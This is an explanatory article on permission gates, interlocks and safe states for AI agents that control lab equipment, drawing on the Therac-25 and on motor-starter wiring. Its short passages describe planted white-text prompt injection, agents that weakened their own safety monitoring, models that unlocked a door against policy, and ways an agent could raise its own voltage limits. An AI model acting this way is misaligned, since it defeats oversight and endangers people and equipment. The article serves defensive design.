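# Deny-by-default permission gates and interlocks for AI agents that control physical equipment

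## What a permission gate is, and why physical equipment gets one

A permission gate is a software check between an AI agent and a device. When the agent requests an action that would change the device, the gate allows or refuses it. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. Researchers have connected such agents to X-ray microscopes, ion traps, scanning tunneling microscopes and a small camera board that watches fruit-fly pupae, and home-automation systems let them control lights, thermostats and locks. Many of these interfaces let the agent read freely but refuse every change until a person has enabled that kind of change. Some also prevent two permissions from being on at the same time.

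A read only returns information, such as a heater's temperature or a motor's position. A write, or state-changing action, alters the device or its settings. A tool whose name suggests a read can perform a write. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. They advise giving an agent a single tool for acquiring an image instead of separate controls for motors, shutter and detector. If that tool moves motors to acquire the image, a gate has to treat it as a write.

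### One request, from the model to the heater

Suppose a researcher types "set the heater to 80 °C" to an agent that controls a sample stage. The request passes through several places and can stop at any of them.

1. The model reads the sentence along with everything else in its context: standing instructions, earlier readings, perhaps a manual. It may decline, or ask which heater. Otherwise it writes a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments, here the temperature function with "heater 1" and "80".
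2. The harness, the program that runs the model and passes its calls on, receives the call. It can pause and ask a person to approve.
3. The call reaches a tool server, often one that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which a server offers tools to an agent. The server can check whether anyone has enabled writes, whether heater 1 is among the permitted devices and whether 80 lies in the permitted range.
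4. A driver, or at a large facility a whole control system, turns the call into commands that the heater's controller accepts. It can reject the call because another program is using the heater.
5. The controller's own firmware can reject a setpoint above its maximum.
6. A thermal cut-out can break the heater's circuit at a fixed temperature, whatever number the controller holds.

Real systems spread their checks along this path. In the self-driving laboratory of *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), where software proposes and runs measurements, the agent's own process first checks the arguments, the emergency-stop state and the limits of the approved campaign. A backend then verifies that the sample exists. A separate device service claims the instrument and compares the request with a list of approved methods. If any stage fails, the agent receives a structured error.

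Builders of harnesses and builders of tool servers can easily leave the permission gate to each other. The MCP specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses when to call them. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and on the protocol's blog Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how a harness might approve read-only tools automatically and ask for confirmation before running destructive ones. But these labels are hints, and they stop nothing unless the harness acts on them. The Argonne team deliberately left human approval out of its tool server, BAIT MCP, because the operator sits at the harness. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a harness without its own approval step "will actuate hardware without review".

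They therefore recommend enforcing the distinction between reads and writes at a lower level, in a dedicated gateway to the control system. The gateway is read-only by default and allows writes only to the channels that a particular workflow needs to change. Changing the agent's code cannot lift that restriction, because the gateway sits below that code.

### Prompts, gates and protective hardware

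An instruction in a prompt, a gate in software and a cut-out in a heater fail in very different ways, though people often group them together as an agent's "safeguards".

A line in the prompt, such as "never heat the stage above 60 °C", is advice to the model. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such advice by asking six configurations of openly downloadable models to unlock a front door when the recorded state of the house did not authorize it. The models unlocked it in 87% of cases with no rule and in 91% with a one-line rule to confirm first that the resident was home. The rule named the right condition, but nothing made the models check it. A coded check outside the model blocked all 682 forbidden requests and allowed all 150 legitimate ones. These were mid-sized models running on local machines, and no real lock was attached, so the 91% is weak evidence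 about the strongest current models. The result for the coded check should carry over better, because the check never reads the text of the message and so a persuasive message cannot sway it.

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. An agent cannot open a gate through a misreading like this if the gate's permissions are stored in a setting outside the conversation.

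The gate is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same call in the same circumstances. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defense for agents. The policy usually works from an allowlist, a list of the devices, tools or values that the agent may use. Under deny by default, the gate refuses anything that nobody has expressly permitted. The laboratory platform in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) applies this rule to the entire installation. It starts in a dry run that touches no device, and a person must make one explicit configuration change before it will use real hardware. An allowlist can then restrict the choice of experiments further. Besides names and ranges, a gate can check whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine, as *ConfGuard* does. This check can catch a number that comes from a permitted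 source but makes no sense for the machine in its current state.

An interlock is a rule that blocks an action or a permission while a stated condition holds. It can be built into wiring, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open, or into software. BAIT MCP relies on a software interlock in the server that runs scans at the beamline. Scans and writes share a single slot in that server, so a write that arrives during a scan fails. Reads run in the background and still succeed during a scan. The interlock covers only what passes through the server, so it cannot detect an operator moving the same motor by hand or a second program with its own connection.

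Protective hardware keeps working when the software above it is wrong. Du and colleagues want builders to treat the agent as a fallible operator and give final authority to existing machine-protection systems and the human operator. In *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), one of the fruit-fly project's main defenses is a person who can walk over and pull the plug. But protective hardware is coarse. A cut-out set at 150 °C protects the heater and perhaps the building, but not a protein sample that spoils at 60 °C.

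Pulling the plug is also a safeguard only if "off" is safe. Equipment is in a safe state when someone can leave it without causing harm, and for a cooling pump or a week-long experiment that state may well be "running". The fruit-fly instrument has a fixed program that keeps the critical measurement going when the agent fails. *La Agente Óptima* applies similar reasoning to its status checks. If the software cannot determine whether an experiment is still running, it records "unknown" and leaves the experiment alone, because its designers judge that destroying a running experiment over a failed check is far worse than diagnosing a problem late.

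### Where bad commands come from

An agent can make a harmful request for 80 °C by mistake, for example when the researcher meant the other heater or wrote 80 °F in the notebook. It can also make the request because of text that somebody planted. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built for trapped-ion experiments at Duke University and the University of Maryland. The gate is designed to guard against both reasoning errors and adversarial content that reaches the agent through, say, an experiment log or an error message. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives an example of planted text, written in white on a white page of a paper that the agent has to summarize. The model receives its instructions and that page as one stream of text, with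 no unforgeable mark of who wrote which part.

A command can also be wrong because the agent's information is out of date. For example, the agent may have read 25 °C and an empty chamber ten minutes ago, before a colleague filled the chamber with solvent. *Words to World* (2026), a set of simulated physical tasks for language models, includes a biology laboratory in which the harness checks how recent the agent's observation is before executing an operation. After an uncertain or partial result, the agent has to observe again before it retries. The door policy of Zhan and colleagues likewise rejects any sign of the resident's presence that is more than 30 seconds old.

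A gate examines the call itself, so it doesn't need to identify which of these causes produced it. But a gate that checks only whether the device is on a list and the value is within range will pass a stale call for 80 °C just as it would a fresh one. Blocking the stale call requires an added freshness check.

### The case for refusing by default

The argument for deny by default is older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for protection mechanisms and credited the idea to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The principle is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed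 in normal use.

A missing entry is noticed sooner in a list of what an agent may change than in a list of what it may not. If a laboratory forgets to put the heater on the list of permitted equipment, the agent's first request for 80 °C is refused, the researcher complains, and someone adds the heater that afternoon. If it keeps a list of forbidden equipment instead and forgets the high-voltage supply that arrived last month, the omission has no visible effect until the agent uses the supply.

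Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about stored information, where a backup can often repair an unwanted change. Many physical writes have no backup; a heated sample, for example, does not return to its earlier condition when the heater cools. Du and colleagues ask for human confirmation of consequential or irreversible instrument actions, and the trapped-ion system of Wang and colleagues never automatically approves operations that risk irreversible hardware damage.

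The state of the device may also be unknown to everyone, including the agent. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) reports on agents that prepared the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope, which images a surface by holding a very fine metal point just above it. Nobody can directly measure the condition of the point's last few atoms, and attempts to improve it often have uncertain effects. The agents completed the task, but in some runs they recognized abnormal behavior and could not identify its cause from their data. Different physical states can produce the same readings. A human operator can look into the chamber, but an agent has only its digital connection to the instrument. Whoever writes a blocklist must foresee which actions will do harm, which is hard when no instrument directly measures the device's condition.

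Programmers normally test a doubtful change on a copy first. Wang and colleagues can do this for much of their apparatus by running the agent's script in a simulator that records every hardware operation the script would perform. The simulator does not cover the waveform generator that drives one of their magnetic coils, so a person has to authorize calls to it. When the simulation cannot produce a verdict, for instance because its host computer is down, the system blocks the call and passes it to a person.

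The argument for denying by default is weaker in one respect for equipment than for files. Saltzer and Schroeder call a mistaken refusal "a safe situation", and for a file it nearly always is. But suppose the heater is already at 200 °C and climbing, and the agent asks to turn it down. A gate with no permission for the heater refuses that request too, and the temperature keeps rising. Refusing a request is safe only if what the equipment is already doing is safe. Denying by default does not solve this problem by itself, but a designer can permit moves toward the safe state in advance, or leave them to the cut-out and the operator.

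### The undecidability objection

One objection is that fixed permissions cannot control an agent. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed permission set. The proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

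No verifier can correctly classify every agent as "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose a verifier V could. For any program M and input w, we could build an agent with instructions to ignore everyone, simulate M on w, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if M halts. V would classify this agent as "unsafe" exactly when M halts, so V would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Shi and colleagues extend the argument to checks made during the run. Listing the files in a directory is harmless, but it can also be preparation for deleting them. Determining a step's purpose would require predicting the rest of the run, which raises the halting problem again. They conclude that permission should vary with how far the system can currently trust the agent. In their scheme, an action proceeds without human approval only when a trust score, divided by a score for the damage the action could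 do, exceeds a threshold. When the ratio falls in a middle band, a person decides.

The theorem concerns idealized agents with unlimited memory and time. A real agent has limited amounts of both, so someone could in principle check every run it might make. Nobody could do this in practice, so the lesson against certifying agents in advance still applies.

Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that a gate does not need such a certificate. The model only proposes an action from a finite set *A*. A fixed function σ takes the action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". Separate code executes what σ allows. Their theorem states that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside *A* or that σ denies. "Correctly implemented" here means that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and must be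 passed through by every call.

Shi and colleagues showed that nobody can predict whether the agent from the proof will request a deletion, but the gate can block the deletion without determining whether M halts. If M runs forever, no request arrives. If M halts, the request arrives and the gate refuses it, because deletion is not on the list.

The reply does depend heavily on its assumptions. If σ is correct and unavoidable, the conclusion follows almost by definition, but meeting those two conditions in an actual laboratory is hard. Saltzer and Schroeder called the central requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. A forgotten serial cable from the agent's computer to the heater is enough to break it. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) claims the same type of guarantee for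 its own gate and lists the assumptions behind it, including a correct policy and correct information about identity and state. Correct information about the heater's state requires a working thermometer in the right place, but for the microscope tip it may require a measurement that nobody can make.

The theorem also does not show that the policy is a good one. Bhattarai and Vu claim to secure authorization, not overall safety. A person with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. Wang and colleagues similarly limit their gate to enforcing caps on power and other such bounds, and it does not judge whether an experiment is sensible. Shi and colleagues' point about sequences also still applies. Closing a valve and heating a vessel may each be fine separately, but heating the vessel with the valve closed is not. An interlock can block that combination only if someone anticipated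 it.

Bhattarai and Vu concede that designing a gate is "genuinely difficult" and that a conservative one will sometimes block legitimate actions. Their proposed targets are no forbidden calls executed, fewer than 5% false refusals (safe and wanted actions that the gate blocks), less than a 10% loss in completed tasks, and a median decision time under 50 milliseconds. They report no measurements for any of these targets. Speed looks like the smallest concern, since the coded check by Zhan and colleagues took about one millisecond per decision. The targets for false refusals and lost work matter more, because the theorem also holds for a gate that refuses everything.

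## How two permissions are kept from being on together: motor starters, the Therac-25 and a worked design

The usual way to block a dangerous combination of two actions is to allow at most one of their permissions to be on at a time. Railway engineers have done this since the nineteenth century by linking the levers in a signal box so that a signalman cannot set two conflicting routes. A reversible electric motor needs similar protection, and its circuit is small enough to follow wire by wire.

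### The reversing motor starter

A three-phase motor draws its power through three wires, and swapping any two of them reverses the motor. A reversing starter therefore contains two contactors, heavy switches that an electromagnet pulls shut. The forward contactor connects the three supply lines to the motor in order, and the reverse contactor connects them with two lines swapped. If both close at once, the swapped wiring joins two supply phases directly. As Miskiewicz explains in *Reversing Motor Contactors*, this short circuit is far more violent than an ordinary overload. It can burn the conductors.

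Lee and Flinn (2020), in *Basic Motor Control*, a textbook for electricians, describe two interlocks that keep a motor's forward and reverse contactors from closing together. The electrical interlock uses a small extra contact on each contactor that opens when the contactor closes. The electrician wires the forward contactor's extra contact into the line that feeds the reverse contactor's coil, and vice versa. While the motor runs forward, pressing the reverse button has no effect because current cannot reach the reverse coil. In the mechanical interlock, a contactor pushes a physical barrier into the other's path as it closes. If the wiring fails and both coils receive current, only one contactor can close fully, and the other chatters loudly. Lee and Flinn treat the mechanical interlock as a last resort behind the wiring.

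Interlock wiring is easy to defeat by accident. Miskiewicz, who writes for a company that sells contactors, describes a hoist that works from its own buttons but trips its protection when someone uses the remote station. The installer connected the remote switch downstream of the interlock contact, so remote commands bypass it. A packaging machine has the interlock in automatic mode but not in manual mode, where the designer relied on a forward/reverse selector switch whose contacts can overlap as it turns. A conveyor that lost its mechanical interlock during a repair runs normally when each direction is tested separately, and trips only when an operator commands reverse before the forward contactor has released. Tests of an exclusion rule therefore have to cover the changeover as well as the two settings.

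Heat can also weld one of a contactor's contacts shut, leaving the contactor partly closed after its coil loses power. The trade article *Using 2NO/2NC Contacts to Make Motor Starters More Fail‑Safe* recommends a separate feedback contact to confirm that the contactor opened when commanded off. The feedback contact can still miss a single welded pole, because it follows the moving part of the contactor.

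A motor can keep turning after its contactor has fully opened. Kuphaldt and Haughery (2020), in *Motor Circuits and Control*, give the example of a large fan that coasts after the operator presses stop. Reversing it too early draws excessive current and wears out the drive, so they add a relay that locks out the opposite direction for several seconds. Lee and Flinn instead use a switch on the motor's shaft that blocks the opposite direction until the shaft has stopped. The relay's delay depends on an estimate of how long the fan will coast. If a technician later fits a heavier fan, that estimate is wrong, but the shaft switch still works.

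### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died of the overdose or its complications. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. They never saw AECL's internal development records, and their explanation of the faulty code relies on the description AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

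The Therac-25 had two treatment modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a metal target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. A third turntable position had a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and the beam should have been off there. The dangerous combination was the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron or alignment position.

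The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software to control and check the turntable. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company left out software errors and assigned a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode" without justification.

**The fast edit.** Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and corrected the letter. Leveson and Turner trace the overdose through the program:

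1. The operator enters "x" and moves through the form to the command line. The program treats data entry as complete and begins setting the machine for an X-ray beam. Its magnets take about 8 seconds to set.
2. Within those 8 seconds she moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line.
3. One part of the program reads the new letter and moves the turntable to the electron position.
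4. The part that sets the magnets looks for edits only during its first short delay, because it then clears the flag that triggers the check. It misses the correction, and the X-ray beam settings remain.
5. The screen shows electron mode and "beam ready". Nothing in the program compares the beam settings with the turntable.

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area of about a centimeter. The form on the screen had room for only one mode letter, so it could never show both modes. The exclusion still failed because two parts of the program acted on that letter at different times.

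After the first overdose, the Therac-25's console displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units out of 202 because the beam had saturated the radiation detectors. The fault also triggered only a "pause", so the operator could continue by pressing "P". She pressed it, as she normally did after a pause, and the patient received a second dose while trying to get off the table. Harmless stops were common. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An agent's tool can repeat this design by returning a bare error code and an easy way to retry.

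The last Therac-25 accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. Leveson and Turner explain that a one-byte variable controlled whether the program checked the turntable before treatment. Any nonzero value triggered the check. The program set the variable by adding one to it on each pass through a setup routine, which ran several hundred times per treatment. A byte can count only to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator issued the "set" command when the variable was at zero and the turntable was still in the mirror position, and the beam came on. The patient, who was due 86 rads in all, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

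AECL fixed the counter by setting it to the same nonzero value on each pass. The deeper fault was that zero, which the variable reached by accident, meant "go ahead". Under deny by default, zero would have meant "refuse", and the same overflow would have caused an unexplained delay.

AECL was slow to look beyond individual faults. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It redesigned the sensing and claimed that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant and the Canadian regulator asked for a position sensor independent of the computer, but AECL did not install one at that time. After the Tyler accidents, AECL first responded with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape the contacts open.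 The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard.

Leveson and Turner report that after the second accident at Yakima, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's corrections eventually included that interlock, along with an independent position sensor and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The earlier software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. AECL also agreed to replace the bare error codes with meaningful messages and to make dose malfunctions require a full reset.

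The older Therac-20 shows how much the hardware mattered. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. Leveson and Turner recount how he traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the form, and then to the same bug that had killed patients in the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because protective circuits kept the beam off. The two machines differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment.

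Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Leveson added in *The Therac-25*, thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An agent's permission gate is also software, so if the forbidden combination could injure someone, the gate needs a hardware interlock below it that works without the gate's computer.

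### A chamber with two permissions

This illustrative design uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A vacuum chamber has a 5,000-volt power supply and a vent valve that lets air in. An agent may read the voltage and the pressure at any time. Permission H lets it turn on the high voltage, and permission V lets it open the vent valve. Sparks form more easily in low-pressure air than in air at normal pressure or in a good vacuum. Venting brings the chamber through that low-pressure range while it fills, so H and V must never be on together.

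A simple gate stores two switches, H and V, and checks that H is off before it turns V on. Suppose a researcher turns H off and then turns V on one second later. The check passes, and the agent opens the valve onto live equipment.

One reason is that H covers what the agent may do next. If the agent has already energized the supply, withdrawing H leaves the supply at 5,000 volts until somebody sends a command to switch it off. That command must not require H, or the agent could not switch off the supply after H was withdrawn.

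The other reason is that a supply stays charged for a while after it has been switched off. If its voltage decays with a time constant of 2 seconds, the voltage *U* after *t* seconds is

*U* = 5,000 × e^(−*t*/2).

After one second about 3,000 volts remain. If the designer regards 50 volts as safe, the wait is

*t* = 2 × ln(5,000 / 50) = 2 × ln(100) ≈ 9.2 seconds.

V should wait for a measured voltage, as the motor waits for its shaft switch, rather than for a fixed time. A 10-second delay, like the one Kuphaldt and Haughery's relay gives the coasting fan, would leave 34 volts if everything works. If a fault in the discharge circuit doubles the time constant to 4 seconds, 410 volts would remain.

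Measurements can also fail. A disconnected voltmeter may read zero, which looks safe, just as the Therac-25's saturated detectors showed a low dose during an overdose. To guard against this, the gate can require both the 10-second wait and a low reading, and accept the reading only from a meter that showed about 5,000 volts while the supply was on.

The chamber has a delay in the other direction too. Closing the vent valve does not restore the vacuum, so H has to wait until the pumps have removed the air. The two switches become two sets of conditions:

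- V can turn on only if H is off, no command to the supply is still running, and the measured voltage is below 50 volts.
- H can turn on only if V is off, a sensor shows that the valve is closed, and the measured pressure is below a set limit.

The gate should repeat the measurements before each call that uses the permission, because a colleague may have switched on the supply from its front panel after the gate turned V on. A voltage-sensing relay in the valve's power line would serve the same purpose as the motor starter's mechanical barrier. It would cut the valve's power whenever more than 50 volts were present, so the valve could not open even if V were on.

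### Four answers to a conflicting request

Suppose H is on, the supply is at 5,000 volts, and the gate receives a request to turn on V. The designer has to decide in advance what the gate will do.

The gate can **refuse the second request**, as in Lee and Flinn's basic circuit, where the reverse button has no effect until somebody presses stop. The measurement in progress continues undisturbed, and the rule is easy to test. However, whoever wanted to vent the chamber now has to find out what is blocking the request. A good refusal message can provide much of that information. Five seconds after the supply goes off, the gate could return "Vent refused: supply at 410 V, limit 50 V, about 4 seconds to go." An agent can then wait. If the message says that H is still on for another user's measurement, the agent needs to respond differently, because waiting a few seconds will not help.

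**The gate should revoke the first permission before granting the second.** Lee and Flinn describe a version of the starter in which pressing reverse disconnects the forward coil and energizes the reverse coil in one movement. This is quick, but the sudden reversal can be hard on the motor. In the chamber, the gate would switch the supply off, turn H off, wait about nine seconds for the voltage to fall, and then turn V on. The order matters because granting V first would leave both permissions on. If the voltage stays at 300 volts, the gate stops with both permissions off.

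The drawback is that a request for V now also stops whatever was using the high voltage, so an agent that was never meant to interrupt experiments can do so by asking to vent. This approach suits cases in which the new request moves the equipment toward its safe state and the interrupted work is easy to repeat.

**A person must switch the first permission off.** The gate refuses the second permission while H is on, and the agent cannot turn H off itself. This makes sense if somebody turned H on for a reason that no sensor records. But an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning, and a person who gets many such requests may stop examining them, as the operator at Tyler had stopped worrying about pauses.

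**One selector can replace the switches.** The gate stores a single setting, which can be "none", "high voltage" or "vent". It cannot record both permissions as on, so a careless edit to the settings cannot create that combination. The advantage grows with the number of permissions. Six independent switches have 2⁶ = 64 settings, and 57 of them have two or more switches on. A selector for the same six permissions has seven settings, including "none".

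A selector can also rule out acceptable settings. If H and V are the only conflicting pair among the six permissions, 48 of the 64 settings are acceptable, and a seven-position selector rules out 41 of those. The designer can instead use a three-position selector for H and V and leave the other four permissions as switches. That allows exactly the 3 × 2⁴ = 48 acceptable settings.

The selector still needs one of the other methods when somebody tries to turn it, because the voltage changes more slowly than the setting. The single letter on the Therac-25's form was also a selector. For the chamber, the best combination is probably a selector that the gate locks in the "high voltage" position until somebody has switched the supply off and the voltage has fallen. Factories do something similar with a trapped key. A worker can remove the key to a dangerous area from the power switch only after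 turning the power off.

### Simultaneous requests, restarts and expiry

Even a correct rule can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose both permissions are off, the chamber is evacuated and the supply is discharged:

1. The gate receives a request for H, checks V and finds it off.
2. Before it has acted on that result, it receives a request for V, checks H and finds it off.
3. It turns H on.
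4. It turns V on.

Each check was correct when the gate made it. The remedy is to make the update atomic, so that the check and the change form one step that no other request can interrupt. Leveson and Turner, in *Therac-25 software development and design*, point out that the Therac-25's program lacked this protection. Its "test" and "set" operations on shared variables "are not indivisible", and the resulting race conditions played an important part in the accidents. (A race condition is a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order.)

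Even with a selector, two requests can both read "none", and the second can then overwrite the first. The record shows only "vent", but the first agent has already been told that it holds H, and its command may be on the way to the supply. To prevent this, the gate must change the selector only if it is still at "none" at the moment of writing, and must check it again before passing on each command. If two servers control the same chamber, they also need to share one record, since an atomic update on one server cannot protect a copy on the other.

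Relay circuits can have race conditions too. Lee and Flinn describe a "dangerous jog circuit", in which a motor should run only while the operator holds down a button. When the operator lets go, the button's contacts sometimes spring back before the motor's contactor opens. The circuit then keeps the contactor energized, and the motor continues to run.

A command can keep running after the check that allowed it. Suppose the agent starts a steady ramp from zero to 5,000 volts over 60 seconds. The voltage passes 50 volts after 0.6 seconds, so a measurement in the first half second looks safe although the voltage is rising. This is why V's conditions require that no command be running. Turning H off does not stop the ramp if the supply's own firmware is running it. The gate has to send a stop command, wait for the supply to confirm it, and then measure the voltage.

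Railway engineers have long dealt with the same problem. Once a signalman has cleared a train to proceed, the track switches on its route stay locked until the train has passed. If the signalman withdraws the clearance, the switches stay locked until an approaching train has had time to stop.

**Restarting with both switches on.** If a gate stores its switches in a file, both may be on when it restarts. Somebody may have edited the file by hand, or the computer may have crashed between writing one change and the other. A gate that checks only new requests will load the forbidden combination and keep running, so it has to check the stored settings too. Since the file may not show which permission was granted last, the cautious choice is to turn both off.

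Lee and Flinn draw a similar distinction between machines that come back on by themselves after a power cut, as lights do, and machines that stay off until somebody presses a button, as a microwave oven does. They recommend that table saws and conveyor belts stay off, because they could injure someone by starting unexpectedly, and that sump pumps and ventilation restart by themselves, because staying off could cause damage. An agent's permissions should stay off after the gate restarts until somebody restores them. The supply may have stayed on during the restart, perhaps in the middle of a ramp, so the gate has to check whether the supply is running a command and measure the voltage and pressure before it grants any permission.

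**Expiring grants.** A permission that expires after 15 minutes limits the harm from a switch that somebody forgot. Expiry changes only the gate's record, not the equipment. If V expires with the valve open, the record shows V off while air is still entering the chamber. The valve sensor and the pressure limit prevent the gate from granting H in that state, and the agent must still be able to close the valve without V. If a command would outlast its grant, the gate can refuse it, or let it finish and treat the permission as in use until then. The gate should measure elapsed time instead of reading the system clock, because an automatic clock correction could otherwise lengthen a grant.

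Two agents can deadlock, each waiting for something the other holds. Suppose one agent holds H and is waiting for the only data recorder. A second agent holds the recorder and is waiting for V, which it cannot get until the first gives up H. The first will keep H until it has recorded its measurement, so both can wait forever without breaking any rule. The designer can prevent this by making agents request everything they need at once, or always in the same order. If the gate switches the supply off when H expires, and switching off is safe for that equipment, expiry can also end the deadlock, but it leaves one agent's work unfinished.

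A broken sensor can block the chamber in much the same way. If the voltmeter fails, V never turns on, and a technician may need to vent the chamber to repair the voltmeter. The workaround has to be a manual procedure that a person carries out, such as disconnecting the supply and grounding the electrode with an insulated rod, because a software override that the agent can use would defeat the interlock.

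### Changing a limit and acting under it

Suppose the gate caps the supply at 1,000 volts for ordinary work, although the hardware can reach 5,000. A third permission, L, allows its holder to change that cap. An agent with both H and L could raise the cap to 5,000 volts and then request 5,000 volts. The gate would allow both calls, so only the hardware would effectively limit the voltage.

Making H and L mutually exclusive does not solve this, because the agent can use L to raise the cap, give up L, obtain H and energize the supply to 5,000 volts without the two permissions ever being on together. With H and V, the danger lasts only while the voltage or the air remains in the chamber, so the gate can wait for it to pass, but a changed limit remains until somebody changes it back.

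L and H therefore have to be held by different parties, as well as being on at different times. The simplest arrangement is to give L only to a person, through a login the agent cannot use. If the agent needs to propose new limits, any change can automatically turn H off, and the person who turns it back on can see the new limit first. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include a general form of this idea, separation of privilege, in which a mechanism needs two keys that different people can hold.

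Keeping H and L from being on together still prevents a narrower problem, changing a limit while a command is running. Suppose the agent has begun a ramp to 5,000 volts under an approved cap of 5,000, and a researcher then lowers the cap to 1,000. The gate checked the request against the old cap, so the ramp continues past the new one. Keeping L off until H is off and the ramp has ended prevents this.

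The Therac-25 had a version of this weakness. Leveson and Turner describe a calibration function in its software that let the operator change setup parameters and interlock limits. One correction AECL proposed in 1986 was a separate circuit with a fixed threshold that would shut down the beam independently of the software. Only administrative staff would be able to reset the circuit.

Some settings act as limits but aren't labeled as limits. If the agent can change the voltmeter's scale factor, it can make 500 volts read as 50, and the condition for V will appear to hold. L should therefore cover every value the interlock relies on, including sensor calibrations, time delays and the list of which sensor belongs to which device.

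### When two actions must happen together

A rule that two permissions can never be on together is wrong for equipment that needs both. Lee and Flinn describe a large motor with a separate pump that supplies oil to its bearings. The pump starts first, and a pressure switch lets the main motor start once the oil pressure is high enough. If the pump fails, the main motor runs until the pressure drops and then stops. If the main motor fails, the pump keeps running. Allowing only one motor to run at a time would make the machine useless. The correct interlock allows the main motor to run only while there is enough oil pressure, and lets the pump run alone.

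The shaft switch that prevents a motor from reversing too soon can also be wired to use reversal as a brake. In that circuit, pressing stop energizes the reverse coil while the shaft is still turning forward, and the switch disconnects the coil as soon as the shaft begins to turn backward. A motor built for this stops in a fraction of a second, and a rule against early reversal would remove its brake. A designer cannot tell from a list of tool names whether to forbid early reversal or use it as a brake, because that depends on what the motor and its load can withstand.

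Some actions are dangerous unless they happen at the same time. For example, a heavy table might rest on two motorized jacks, with a gate that lets the agent move only one at a time. Raising the left jack by 10 centimeters and then the right would tilt the table and might tip its load off. The agent could alternate between the jacks in millimeter steps, but a single tool that raises both together, under one permission, would be safer. If one jack stalls, the tool must stop the other.

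## Bench instruments and accelerators: write lists, value ranges and a shared lock

The simplest gates compare a requested number with a stored limit. They differ mainly in who can change that limit and what happens when nobody has set one. Several developers have published such gates for bench power supplies and oscilloscopes as open-source tool servers, and one large instrument manufacturer offers its own.

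### Limits on a bench power supply

A bench power supply feeds a circuit at whatever voltage its user sets. The RS PRO RS-3005P delivers up to 30 volts and 5 amps, enough to destroy many circuit boards designed for 3.3 volts. Its built-in maximum protects the supply, so the board needs a separate, lower limit.

*rs3005p-mcp*, by the developer Gigaclank, keeps that limit in a file of device profiles, which the operator supplies when starting the server. A profile can cap the voltage, current and power, and limit how fast the voltage changes. The server rejects any request outside the active profile, and none of its tools can edit a profile.

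The agent can, however, use `select_device` to switch from the default profile named at launch to any other profile in the file. If the new profile is wider than the old one, the call must include `confirm_widen=true`. The agent sets this argument itself, so the requirement may prevent an accidental switch, but it won't stop an agent that wrongly concludes that the 24-volt profile is correct. A person is involved only if the harness asks for approval. An operator who wants a firm limit can supply a file with a single profile.

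The server also rereads the profile file whenever the agent connects or selects a device, so the operator doesn't have to restart the server after editing the file. But a coding agent often has its own tools for editing files on the same computer. If it can write to the profile file, it can raise the limit and then select the device again. The operator can prevent this by making the file read-only for the agent's account.

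Without a profile file, the server enforces only the hardware limits of 30 volts and 5 amps, so the agent can use the supply's full range. The server reports this at every connection.

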